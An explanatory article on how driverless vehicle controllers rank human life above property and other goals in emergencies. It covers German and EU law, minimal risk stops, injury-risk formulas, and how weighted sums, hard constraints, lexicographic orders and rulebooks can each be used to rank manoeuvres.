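# Putting human life first in automated emergency decisions

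## What an automated controller decides in an emergency, and who requires it to put life first

An automated vehicle is a car, bus or aircraft that travels without a human driver or pilot in control. Its controller, the software that chooses and carries out the vehicle's movements, normally follows a plan that keeps everyone nearby safe. An emergency is a situation in which that plan is no longer safe and there may be no available action that meets every requirement. The controller must still choose what to do, because continuing unchanged is also a choice. Since 2017, a German expert commission, the German parliament and the European Commission have each written that it should protect human life first. Their texts leave engineers to decide some of the details needed to implement this in software.

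Suppose a small driverless bus is travelling at 50 km/h with two passengers standing inside when a pedestrian steps off the kerb from behind an advertising column, 14 metres ahead. An empty delivery van is standing on the other side of the solid centre line, and a cyclist is riding in a cycle lane to the right. The bus needs 0.3 seconds to respond and can then slow by 7 metres per second every second. It travels about 4 metres before the brakes act and nearly 14 more before it stops, so it needs about 18 metres in all, 4 more than the distance to the pedestrian.

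| Manoeuvre | Likely result | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently, stay in lane | Strikes the pedestrian at about 43 km/h; passengers keep their footing | Safety of the pedestrian |
| Brake hard, stay in lane | Strikes the pedestrian at about 27 km/h; passengers may fall | Safety of the pedestrian and passengers |
| Brake and steer left | Misses the pedestrian, hits the empty van; passengers may fall | Traffic law, property, safety of the passengers |
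| Brake and steer right | Passes behind the pedestrian, may hit the cyclist; passengers may fall | Safety of the cyclist and passengers |

### The controller's loop

The controller arrives at one of these manoeuvres through a cycle that it repeats many times a second. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, divides driving into tasks that make up most of this cycle: steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. Software usually runs these tasks in a fixed order.

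The cycle begins when cameras, radar and laser scanners deliver raw measurements. The software picks out objects and classifies each one, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or van. It then predicts where each could be over the next few seconds. The van will stay where it is, but the pedestrian may walk on, freeze or jump back, so the software predicts a set of possible paths for a person, each with a probability.

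Next the controller generates candidate manoeuvres, each a path with a speed at every point along it, and drops those that the tyres and brakes cannot deliver. It scores the rest. One common method calculates the risk to people by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm, meaning the severity of the injury if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other scores cover damage to property, breaches of traffic law and discomfort. The controller then chooses a candidate by a fixed rule and sends commands to the steering and brakes. A tenth of a second later the bus is 1.4 metres closer, the pedestrian may have noticed it, and the cycle runs again with fresh measurements.

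Four terms describe how designers shape the choice. An objective is a quantity the controller tries to minimise or maximise, such as the risk to the pedestrian or the length of the journey. A weight is a number that sets how much an objective counts relative to the others. Multiplying each objective by its weight and adding the results gives each manoeuvre a single total, called a weighted sum. A hard constraint is a limit that rules out any action exceeding it, whatever the action's other advantages. A priority puts one objective ahead of another. In its strict form, no gain on the lower objective can make up for a loss on the higher one.

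### Why an emergency is different

In ordinary driving these devices rarely conflict. The bus can be safe, lawful, punctual and comfortable at once, and a slightly wrong weight adds only a few seconds to the trip. In an emergency the bus has to give up some of these goals to meet others, and the same error can have serious consequences.

In an emergency, the first thing to run short is time, which engineers measure as time to collision. For a crossing pedestrian, the European regulation defines this as the vehicle's distance from the line along which the person is moving, divided by the vehicle's speed. The bus is 14 metres from that line and travelling at 13.9 metres per second, so the time to collision is about one second. A controller that runs ten cycles a second can make ten decisions in that time, and the first three pass before the brakes take hold.

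The column that hid the pedestrian until the last moment both caused the emergency and left the controller with little information. The regulation's examples of critical situations include heavy rain, low sun that dazzles the cameras, and loss of communication. In its report to the German transport minister, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that no vehicle of the time had all the information needed to assess an accident's consequences reliably. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since then, but what the pedestrian will do in the next half-second is still a guess, and so is the severity of an injury that depends on the person's age and how they fall.

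The third difficulty, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that every manoeuvre open to the bus breaks some requirement. A controller that treated each requirement as a hard constraint would find no permitted action, so some limits have to be relaxed. The European regulation allows for one such case. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle carrying standing or unrestrained passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration at or below 2.4 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for people to stay standing. In emergency operation it may exceed that limit. Without this exception, the bus would have to follow the first row of the table and hit the pedestrian at 43 km/h.

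### Life first in German law

Germany answered earlier than most countries which requirement should be set aside when requirements conflict, and in whose favour. Its Ethics Commission first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, with members from philosophy, law, engineering, the churches and the car industry. In June 2017 it published twenty rules as guidelines without the force of law.

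Under rule 7, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority" when legally protected interests conflict in hazardous situations that remain unavoidable after every technical precaution. Designers must therefore program the system, as far as technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. For the bus, protecting the pedestrian comes before protecting the van. The rule gives less guidance on the two standing passengers, because steering into the van may injure them, which would make the conflict one between people. In rule 8, the Commission took the view that nobody can program choices between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

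Parliament turned the core of this into binding law four years later. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) in the text of the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, has since 2021 contained a set of sections on vehicles that drive themselves within an approved operating area. Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires such a vehicle to obey traffic rules by itself and to have an accident-avoidance system with these properties:

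- (a) its design aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- (b) if harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of how important those interests are, and the protection of human life has the highest priority;
- (c) if danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

A legal interest (*Rechtsgut*) is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. Paragraph (b) applies only when some harm is certain to follow and the available actions would harm different kinds of interest. Until then, only the general duty in (a) applies. Under paragraph (c), the controller may not choose between the pedestrian and the cyclist on the basis of age. The wording of (c) does not settle the separate dispute over whether the controller may prefer two people to one.

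The two German texts also differ on injuries that don't threaten life. The Commission's rule puts preventing any personal injury ahead of preventing property damage. The statute gives human life the highest priority but leaves the ranking of lesser injuries to a general assessment of how important the interests are. Few engineers would choose to protect property over preventing an injury, but a controller that follows the statute literally must distinguish threats to life from threats to health, which is hard to do in the second before a collision.

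The manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the vehicle meets these conditions, and the authority grants the operating permit on that basis. The provision has survived later changes to the Act. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing that the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) finished on 28 May 2026, presents both the priority of human life and the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics as current law. By then parliament had passed a further amending act, the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, had consented to it on 8 May. The change that the research service describes is to the terms used for cars whose driver must still take over on request.

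The ranking has had little use on the road. According to the same briefing, driverless vehicles run in trial projects in many German cities but have not yet been introduced there in significant numbers.

### The minimal risk condition

Many emergencies develop more slowly than the one with the pedestrian, such as when a sensor fails, fog closes in, or the vehicle reaches the edge of its approved area. In these cases the Act requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition (*risikominimaler Zustand*). Section 1d(4) defines this as a state in which the vehicle has stopped in as safe a place as possible and switched on its hazard lights, to ensure the greatest possible safety for its occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic. Either the vehicle or its technical supervisor, a person who oversees it remotely, can start the process.

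Section 1e(2) requires the vehicle to enter this state when it reaches the limits of its system or operating area, when a fault impairs its driving, when the radio link drops or an intruder gains access to the link, and when the supervisor or an occupant deactivates the vehicle. It must also do so when it could continue only by breaking traffic law. For example, if a parked lorry blocks the lane and passing it would mean crossing a solid line, the vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor to approve it. But if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stop.

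The European regulation defines the condition more briefly, as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the regulation, the vehicle should aim to slow by no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. It may leave the condition only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for the new United Nations rules, under which the vehicle should also come to a full stop, with the parking brake on, but how it does so depends on the situation.

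A controlled stop of this kind does not protect the pedestrian, because at 4 metres per second squared the bus needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even with no delay. The safe stop and the priority for human life cover different cases, so a controller needs both.

### European and United Nations rules

The European regulation contains the ranking in nearly the same words as the German Act. Annex II requires the driving system to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". If a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, it also forbids weighting by personal characteristics. The system must not place people outside the vehicle below those inside it, a rule the German provision lacks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised the regulation in March 2026, changing several definitions and adding requirements for automated parking, but left Annex II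 as it was.

The European clause appears among the requirements for normal traffic, next to safe speeds and proper distances, and the passage on emergencies refers to minimising risks to occupants and other road users. This placement suggests that putting life first depends mostly on how the vehicle drives before anything goes wrong. The Ethics Commission had made the same point in its fifth rule, which calls for defensive driving so that dilemmas do not arise. For example, if the bus had passed the advertising column at 30 km/h, it would have stopped in 7.5 metres, with more than six metres to spare, and there would have been no need to rank the four manoeuvres in the table.

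On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Such a system must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer shows this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and through monitoring in service. Fixed pass-or-fail tests play a smaller part, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation, which is not yet in force, will take effect six months after that date unless more than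 a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

Neither the formal notice nor those session reports mention ranking human life above property, though the regulation's own text may do so. The general standard does not include such a ranking, because the European regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of comparable manual driving. A fleet of buses could stay below that level over a year even if its controllers would hit a pedestrian to avoid damaging a van. The German commission ranked animals below people, but their place is still unsettled at the UN. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting.

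Where the law does put human life first, its wording leaves engineers much to decide before they can program it. Neither the German nor the European clause gives a unit for danger to life, so engineers have to decide how to measure it, and how hitting one pedestrian at 27 km/h compares with a fall that may injure two passengers. They also have to decide whether "highest priority" means a strict order or only a very large weight, and whose life the clause means when a pedestrian, a cyclist and two passengers are all in danger within the same second.

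## How danger to people is turned into a number

A controller uses a stand-in measure for people's safety, which it can compute from positions, speeds, sizes and rough masses. Engineers cannot tell it to minimise deaths directly, because whether a pedestrian dies depends on the strength of their bones, how their head lands and how soon an ambulance arrives. No sensor can measure these in the second before a crash.

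The calculation also has to be quick. The method in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) took between 0.26 and 0.43 milliseconds on a notebook computer to estimate the risk between one vehicle and one other road user at one instant. A controller that runs ten cycles a second has time for 230 to 380 such estimates per cycle if it makes them one after another. With three people nearby, it could check roughly 80 to 130 manoeuvres, each at a single instant, which leaves no time to simulate a human body in a crash.

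In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp calculate risk as probability times harm for every road user and every candidate manoeuvre. They designed the measure for fast calculation and published its code.

### From a predicted path to a collision probability

The calculation starts with a neural network that predicts where each road user will be at each moment of the next few seconds. Each prediction is a bivariate normal distribution, which is a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it in two dimensions. The controller then calculates how likely the road user's outline is to overlap the outline of its own vehicle at the position planned for that moment.

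Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, who reuse the same harm formulas, spell out a cheap way to do this. Their software first checks whether the two outlines would overlap if the other road user followed the most likely path exactly. If they would not, it sets the probability to zero and moves on. If they would, it measures the distance D between the vehicle's position and the predicted one, in units of the prediction's own uncertainty (the Mahalanobis distance), and converts it into a probability:

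P = e^(−D²/2)

At D = 0 the probability is 1, at D = 1 it is 0.61, and at D = 2 it is 0.14.

The shortcut can understate or overstate the probability of a collision. A pedestrian whose most likely path clears the bumper by ten centimetres gets a probability of zero, even if the prediction could easily be a metre out. If the planned and predicted positions coincide, the probability is 1, however uncertain the prediction. Tolksdorf and colleagues instead cover each vehicle with overlapping circles that fully enclose it, so the simplified shape can only overstate the probability. This error is safe for a controller that has to keep risk below a limit, but less clearly safe for one that compares manoeuvres, because exaggerating the danger of one manoeuvre makes the controller more likely to choose another.

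### From speed and mass to harm

Harm depends largely on how sharply the collision changes a person's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate this change, written Δv, as

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2·v₁·v₂·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed just before the impact, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one party relative to the other, which is the sum of their speeds in a head-on crash and the difference in a rear-end crash. Multiplying it by the fraction in front gives each party's change in speed, which is larger for the lighter party. Suppose the bus in the advertising column example weighs 3 tonnes and, at 27 km/h, hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is crossing at 5 km/h. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 27 km/h and the bus's by less than 1 km/h.

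A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1, then turns Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The constant c₀ sets how much speed change a person can take before harm becomes likely, c₁ sets how steeply harm rises after that, and c_area adjusts the result for which part of the vehicle is hit. Harm passes 0.5 when c₁·Δv + c_area equals c₀. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They used the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes run by the US road safety agency NHTSA.

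Harm is defined as the probability of an injury graded MAIS3+, which gives the scale a medical basis. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) explains that the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS) classifies injuries from 1 for minor to 5 for life-threatening. Grade 3 is a serious injury, and the plus sign means "this grade or worse". A harm of 0.10 therefore means about ten in a hundred such collisions would injure the person seriously or worse.

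Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, printed a pedestrian curve with all its constants, which makes it possible to put numbers on the bus. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for their sample, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of v km/h is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091·(v − 42.8)))

If the bus brakes hard, it hits the pedestrian at 27 km/h, which gives a result of about 13%. If it brakes gently, it hits the pedestrian at 43 km/h, which gives about 39%. The curve passes 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

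The average curve for injury risk rests on only 202 crashes, none of them with a bus, and the risk depended heavily on the vehicle's shape. The probability of serious injury was 29% with a front as high as the median car's and 60% with one as high as the median pickup's. Δv barely reflects this difference. At the same impact speed, a 2.5-tonne pickup changes a pedestrian's speed only about 2% more than a 1.5-tonne car does, because both are so much heavier than the person. A driverless shuttle with a tall, flat front may well be more dangerous than the average curve suggests.

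### One risk for a whole manoeuvre

A manoeuvre lasts several seconds, and each moment has its own probability and its own harm. Adding up all the products would count the same possible collision many times over. Geisslinger and colleagues take the largest product instead:

R = the maximum over time of p × H

For example, the probability of hitting a pedestrian might be 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60 at three successive moments of a braking manoeuvre, while the harm falls with the speed from 0.16 to 0.12 and then 0.10. Multiplying probability by harm gives 0.032, 0.054 and 0.060, and the risk is the largest of these, 0.060. The true risk can be higher if the pedestrian might either walk on at once or hesitate first, because the early and late collisions are then separate possibilities and the maximum counts only one of them.

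The table shows three manoeuvres in an invented example. A driverless shuttle is carrying two passengers, both seated and belted, when a pedestrian steps into its lane. A van that looks empty is standing at the kerb, and a car with a driver is approaching on the other side of the road. Anyone the table does not name faces no risk.

| Manoeuvre | Person | Collision probability | Harm | Risk per person | Total risk |
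|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| B: swerve into the parked van | Pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| | Each of two passengers | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | |
| C: cross the centre line | Each of two passengers and the oncoming driver | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the harm of 0.10 in A corresponds to an impact at 24 km/h. Because harm is a probability of serious injury, each total is the expected number of seriously injured people. If the same emergency happened a hundred times, A would seriously injure six people, B about four and C three. C has the lowest total even though it has the worst single outcome, a one-in-fifty chance of a head-on crash. The total also does not account for who bears the risk, which is a separate choice.

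Adding risks is a choice, because they can also be combined in other ways. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the injury risks in two colliding vehicles as P₁ + P₂ − P₁·P₂, the probability that someone in at least one of them is injured. If two people each have an injury risk of 0.50, this formula gives 0.75 and the sum gives 1.00, because the formula counts a crash with two victims the same as a crash with one. Geisslinger and colleagues combine independent risks in a similar way, but only for the automated vehicle itself, when they check its risk against a maximum acceptable level.

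### Simpler measures

Some designers measure danger without injury records. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, describes the desired behaviour as a set of rules, each measuring how badly an outcome breaks it. Its example of a rule for minimising harm measures the "kinetic energy transferred to human bodies". Under this rule, any reduction in speed improves the score even when a collision is unavoidable, whereas a rule that only recorded whether a collision happened would give the same score whether or not the car braked.

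Bringing a 75-kilogram pedestrian up to the speed of the bus takes about 2,100 joules at 27 km/h and 5,350 at 43 km/h, or two and a half times as much. At the higher speed, Monfort and Mueller's curves give three times the probability of serious injury and about seven times the probability of death. Energy therefore ranks the two impacts correctly but understates the difference between them, which matters when the controller multiplies energy by a probability. Calculating energy requires no crash data, so gaps in those data don't affect it. But a joule counts the same whether it reaches a passenger through a seat belt or strikes a pedestrian's skull.

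Tolksdorf and colleagues also use energy, but multiply it by a weight that depends on which parts of the vehicles collide. In their test cases, a front-to-side impact has a weight of 20, a front-to-front impact 5 and most others 1. They chose these weights by hand to match the general finding that severity depends on where vehicles strike each other. Their speed terms are also approximate. With one vehicle at 15 metres per second and the other at 5, a head-on crash turns four times as much energy into damage as a rear-end crash if the vehicles stick together. Before weighting, their formula makes the head-on crash only 1.25 times as severe.

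Other studies measure the physical severity of a crash without converting it into a risk of injury. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) scores simulated collisions by Δv alone, with a small allowance for rebound, and describes it as one of the strongest predictors of injury in collisions between vehicles. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, use the speed that remains at impact. In 1,880 simulations of a T-junction, evasive steering cut the average from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. Impact speed is easy to compute and check, but an average of 9 km/h can include a few fast impacts among many avoided ones. Because injury curves rise steeply, those few may account for most of the danger. Impact speed also doesn't reflect whether the shuttle hits a wall,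 a van or a child.

### How accurate injury models are

Published tests of injury models mostly show moderate accuracy, even with full crash records. *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction* (2026), which uses British data, compares its results with earlier ones. A 2021 study of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users in Queensland classified severity correctly in 64% to 72% of cases. A 2024 model of fatal accidents reached an AUC of about 0.72. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a severe case higher than a milder one when both are chosen at random, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Crash records omit much of what decides the outcome, such as behaviour in the last moments.

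Models for ambulance crews do somewhat better. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury Severity Prediction (OSISP) model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.78 and 0.86 for people in US car crashes and 0.74 for people in heavy trucks in Sweden. With the US version set to miss only 5% of the severely injured, the overtriage rate (less badly hurt people flagged as severe) was 59%. These models are meant for use at the scene after a crash, whereas a controller has to make its estimate beforehand, from a predicted impact that may never occur.

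A controller needs accurate probabilities as well as a good AUC, because it multiplies harm by probability and AUC only measures whether a model puts cases in the right order. The same paper describes a Dutch model for injured patients that researchers tested on data from England. Its AUC there was still 0.75, but there were about two and a half times as many severe injuries as it had predicted.

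If a harm model were wrong by the same factor for everyone, the order of A, B and C would not change. But pedestrians and vehicle occupants have separate curves, which can be wrong by different amounts. Suppose the figures for everyone in a vehicle are right, but the pedestrian's harm is really two fifths of what the table gives. A's total then falls to 0.024 and B's to 0.037, while C's stays at 0.030, so A goes from the highest total to the lowest.

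Research from the past two years also casts doubt on whether one smooth curve can cover the whole range of injuries. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control* uses NHTSA's curves for Δv, but applies the curve for minor injury or worse only up to 85 km/h, because above that speed it is inconsistent with the curves for graver injuries. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) finds that in crashes of automated vehicles, the factors behind severity change from one grade to the next. For instance, whether a vehicle was moving straight or turning became more relevant when the prediction shifted from no injury to minor injury. A single logistic curve cannot represent this change because it uses the same constants at every level.

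### Where the number breaks

The totals in the table count only the people the shuttle can detect. If someone is asleep in the van and faces the same probability and harm as the shuttle's passengers, B rises from 0.039 to 0.057, almost equal to A. One more person in the oncoming car, perhaps a child on the back seat, raises C to 0.040, slightly above the original B. Cameras often cannot show how many people are behind tinted or reflective glass. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each road user a single risk value, so a full car counts the same as a car with only a driver.

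The model also counts only collisions. In the first emergency, two passengers were standing in the bus, and hard braking could throw them to the floor. A fall is not a collision with another road user, so their risk in the model would be zero however badly they fell. An engineer who wants to protect standing passengers has to add a term for hard braking and find separate data to support it.

The controller has to classify an object before it can pick a curve. If the software mistakes the pedestrian for a sheet of plastic, the calculated harm in A falls to zero and the controller has no reason to brake. The opposite mistake may make it swerve and put three people at risk for no benefit. Even a correct label can be too coarse, because a single curve for all unprotected people averages over differences in risk. In its analysis of human-driven crashes, Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company, found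 that the risk of moderate and serious injury differs among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and changes with the vehicle's path.

The collision probability is probably the least reliable figure in an emergency, when the pedestrian has been in view for only a moment. Tolksdorf (2026) notes that late detection leads to inaccurate path predictions and so to wrong interventions. The probability of hitting the pedestrian is 0.60 in the table, but A becomes the best choice if the true value is below 0.30, which could easily be so if the person has noticed the shuttle and is about to jump back. A single bell curve represents the pedestrian's possible positions badly, because if they will either jump back or run on, its centre may lie between the two, where they are least likely to be.

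Simulations can hide errors that a real vehicle might make in perception, prediction and control. Li and Okhrin assume that the vehicle perceives its surroundings reliably, and instead of predicting the paths of pedestrians and cyclists, they use the recorded true paths with random noise added. Geisslinger and colleagues predict paths but leave out errors in detecting people and controlling the vehicle, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

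The crash records behind the curves also have gaps. A sample of police-reported crashes misses collisions from which people walked away, so it tends to make slow impacts look more dangerous than they are. Police also grade injuries on a cruder scale than MAIS, so researchers have to convert the grades. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because a child's height changes how the front of a vehicle strikes them, so their curve does not describe children. They also found that US pedestrians face the same risk as German ones at speeds 20% to 40% lower, probably because American vehicles are larger. A harm model with US constants may therefore exaggerate the danger to pedestrians in a German city, and its figures for people in cars may be off by a different amount.

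Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and sex, in line with the ethics commissions and with laws such as Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. But age has a strong effect on injury. With everything else at the sample average, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 20-year-old a 7% probability of serious injury at 27 km/h and a 75-year-old 28%. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (2025) shows the same pattern in British records, where the odds that an injury was serious or fatal were over three times as high for pedestrians above 75 as for children up to five. Leaving age out therefore underestimates the danger to older people in every manoeuvre, but including it would tend to steer vehicles away from them and towards the young. Lawyers could argue about whether estimating how easily someone is injured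 amounts to weighing their life, but leaving age out is the safer reading of the ban, and age can only be guessed from camera images.

Δv also does not account for how a person falls. *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* (2024) compares collisions at different steering angles and finds the worst head injuries where the head hits the ground first. Leaving out the fall is a problem for a controller deciding whether to steer, because its choice affects the fall as well as the speed.

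The last difficulty is how to place death and lifelong injury on one scale. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately do not decide which is worse, but using the probability of a MAIS3+ injury as the measure treats them as equal, because every outcome from grade 3 upwards, including death, counts the same. *EPSM* (2025) ranks death above serious injury for people in vehicles. On its scale from 0 to 1, a crash that will probably kill scores at least 0.8, one that will probably cause serious injury scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and lesser ones score below 0.2. Since "probably" means a chance of 50% or more, a crash with a 45% chance of death scores below 0.8. *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that uses each person's probability of survival. That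 is closer to the legal phrase "protection of human life", but it does not distinguish surviving unhurt from surviving with a lifelong injury.

The choice of scale can reverse a decision. On Monfort and Mueller's curves, about one in 25 serious pedestrian injuries is fatal at 27 km/h, one in ten at 43 km/h and roughly half at 68 km/h, so the same amount of harm includes more deaths at higher speeds. In manoeuvre A, at 24 km/h, the pedestrian's overall chance of dying is about 0.2%. Manoeuvre C has half the total risk of A, but its injuries come from a head-on crash. If more than about one in 13 of those injuries were fatal, C would cause more deaths than A, but a controller that minimised total harm would still choose C.

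## Ways of ranking human safety above every other goal

Once the controller has a risk figure for every person and every manoeuvre, engineers have to decide how much that figure counts against damage, traffic law, comfort and delay. They mostly use one of three methods. A weighted sum gives harm a weight so that it can be traded off against the other objectives, a hard constraint sets a limit on harm, and a lexicographic order ranks manoeuvres by harm first and uses other objectives only to break ties. A manufacturer could describe any of the three as putting human life first, yet they can lead to different manoeuvres in the same emergency.

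The shuttle emergency, in which a pedestrian has stepped into the lane, shows how this works. The table repeats the risks calculated earlier and adds the expected property damage. The expected damage for C is low because there is only a one-in-fifty chance of a head-on crash costing 40,000 euros.

| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Highest risk to one person | Expected property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
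| A: brake in lane | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0 euros |
| B: swerve into the parked van | 0.039 | 0.018 | 20,000 euros |
| C: cross the centre line | 0.030 | 0.010 | 800 euros |

### Putting a price on harm

A weighted sum needs a common unit, and here the simplest is money. If w is the price in euros of one unit of risk, the cost of a manoeuvre is

total = w × risk + damage

One unit of total risk is one expected serious injury, so w is in effect the price of a serious injury. A then costs 0.060w, B costs 0.039w + 20,000 and C costs 0.030w + 800. C is cheaper than A when 0.030w exceeds 800, or when w is above about 26,700 euros. Below that price, the controller brakes in its lane and exposes the pedestrian to the highest risk in the table to save an expected 800 euros. It never chooses B, because C is both safer and cheaper.

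Few people would price a serious injury below 26,700 euros, but the price needed for the controller to choose C changes from one emergency to the next. If C's total risk were 0.059, only slightly below A's, the controller would brake in lane at any price up to 800,000 euros. If C's expected damage were 80,000 euros, the controller would choose C only at a price above about 6.7 million euros, because B's total would be lower than C's at any price below that. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe this dependence on the scenario as a general weakness of weights. They add that people easily misinterpret weights, and that objectives measured in different units often need rescaling first, which makes tuning much harder.

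The controller would also never choose some compromises, whatever the price. Suppose a fourth manoeuvre had a total risk of 0.045 and an expected damage of 700 euros. It would be safer than A and cause less damage than C, but A has a lower total at every price below 46,700 euros and C has a lower total at every price above 6,700 euros, so at least one of them always ranks ahead of it.

Weighted sums remain popular because they always produce an answer, and standard software can find the lowest total in a single calculation.

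### Setting a limit on risk

With a hard constraint, the controller does not need to consider price. Suppose it may not expose any one person to a risk above 0.015. Option A exceeds this limit for the pedestrian and option B exceeds it for the passengers, so it must choose option C, whatever it costs.

The outcome depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.07, all three manoeuvres are allowed, and a controller that then picks the one that best meets its other goals will brake in lane. A hard constraint does not reward going further below the limit, so a loose limit can protect the pedestrian less than a modest penalty on harm would. With a limit of 0.005, no manoeuvre is allowed, and the controller needs a fallback.

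One kind of fallback is a fixed plan that the vehicle can always carry out. In *Rules of the Road* (2020), Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues give every simulated vehicle a reserved backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. They prove that no vehicles collide if each one keeps enough distance to use its backup plan and all of them follow the same rules for taking turns. The proof does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, because pedestrians do not follow those rules. In the shuttle example, the backup plan would be manoeuvre A, which has the highest risk.

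The other kind of fallback is to exceed the limit by as little as possible. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, defines the excess risk of a manoeuvre as

e = max(q − γ, 0)

where q is its risk and γ is the threshold. Every manoeuvre at or below the threshold has an excess of zero, so they all tie and the next objective decides between them. If none meets the threshold, the controller picks the one with the smallest excess. With a threshold of 0.005 on the risk to the most endangered person, the excess is 0.055 for A, 0.013 for B and 0.005 for C, so the controller chooses C. The threshold now works as a maximum acceptable risk, which an action may exceed only if nothing better is available.

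### Ranking by strict order

A lexicographic order compares options on the second objective only when they tie on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With total risk as the first objective, the controller chooses C, which has the lowest risk at 0.030, without considering the damage. It would still choose C if the expected damage were eight million euros. Engineers only have to list the objectives in order of importance, without setting a price or a limit.

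This is the most literal reading of "highest priority" in the German and European texts. It is also the most demanding, because even the smallest difference in risk overrides every lower-ranked goal.

### Rulebooks

A real vehicle has dozens of rules to follow, and nobody may have decided how each one ranks against every other. Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks for this situation. Their definition has three parts:

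- An outcome is everything that happens to the vehicle and everyone around it over the period considered.
- A rule is a function r that gives each outcome a number from zero upwards. Zero means that the outcome respects the rule, and a higher number means a worse violation.
- A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation between them. One rule may rank above another, two may have equal rank, or their relative priority may be left open.

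The priorities between rules then rank the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more severely than y does, x breaks some higher-priority rule less severely than y does.

Suppose the shuttle's rulebook puts risk to people first, with traffic law and property damage below it and no order between those two. C breaks traffic law by crossing the centre line and B does not, but C still ranks higher because it poses less risk to people. Now suppose the shuttle could also scrape along a roadside barrier, with the same total risk as C, no breach of traffic law and 5,000 euros of damage. This option is better than C on traffic law but worse on damage, and the two are equal on risk to people. The rulebook therefore treats them as incomparable, and the controller may choose either. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, so that a specification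 covers only what its writers care about.

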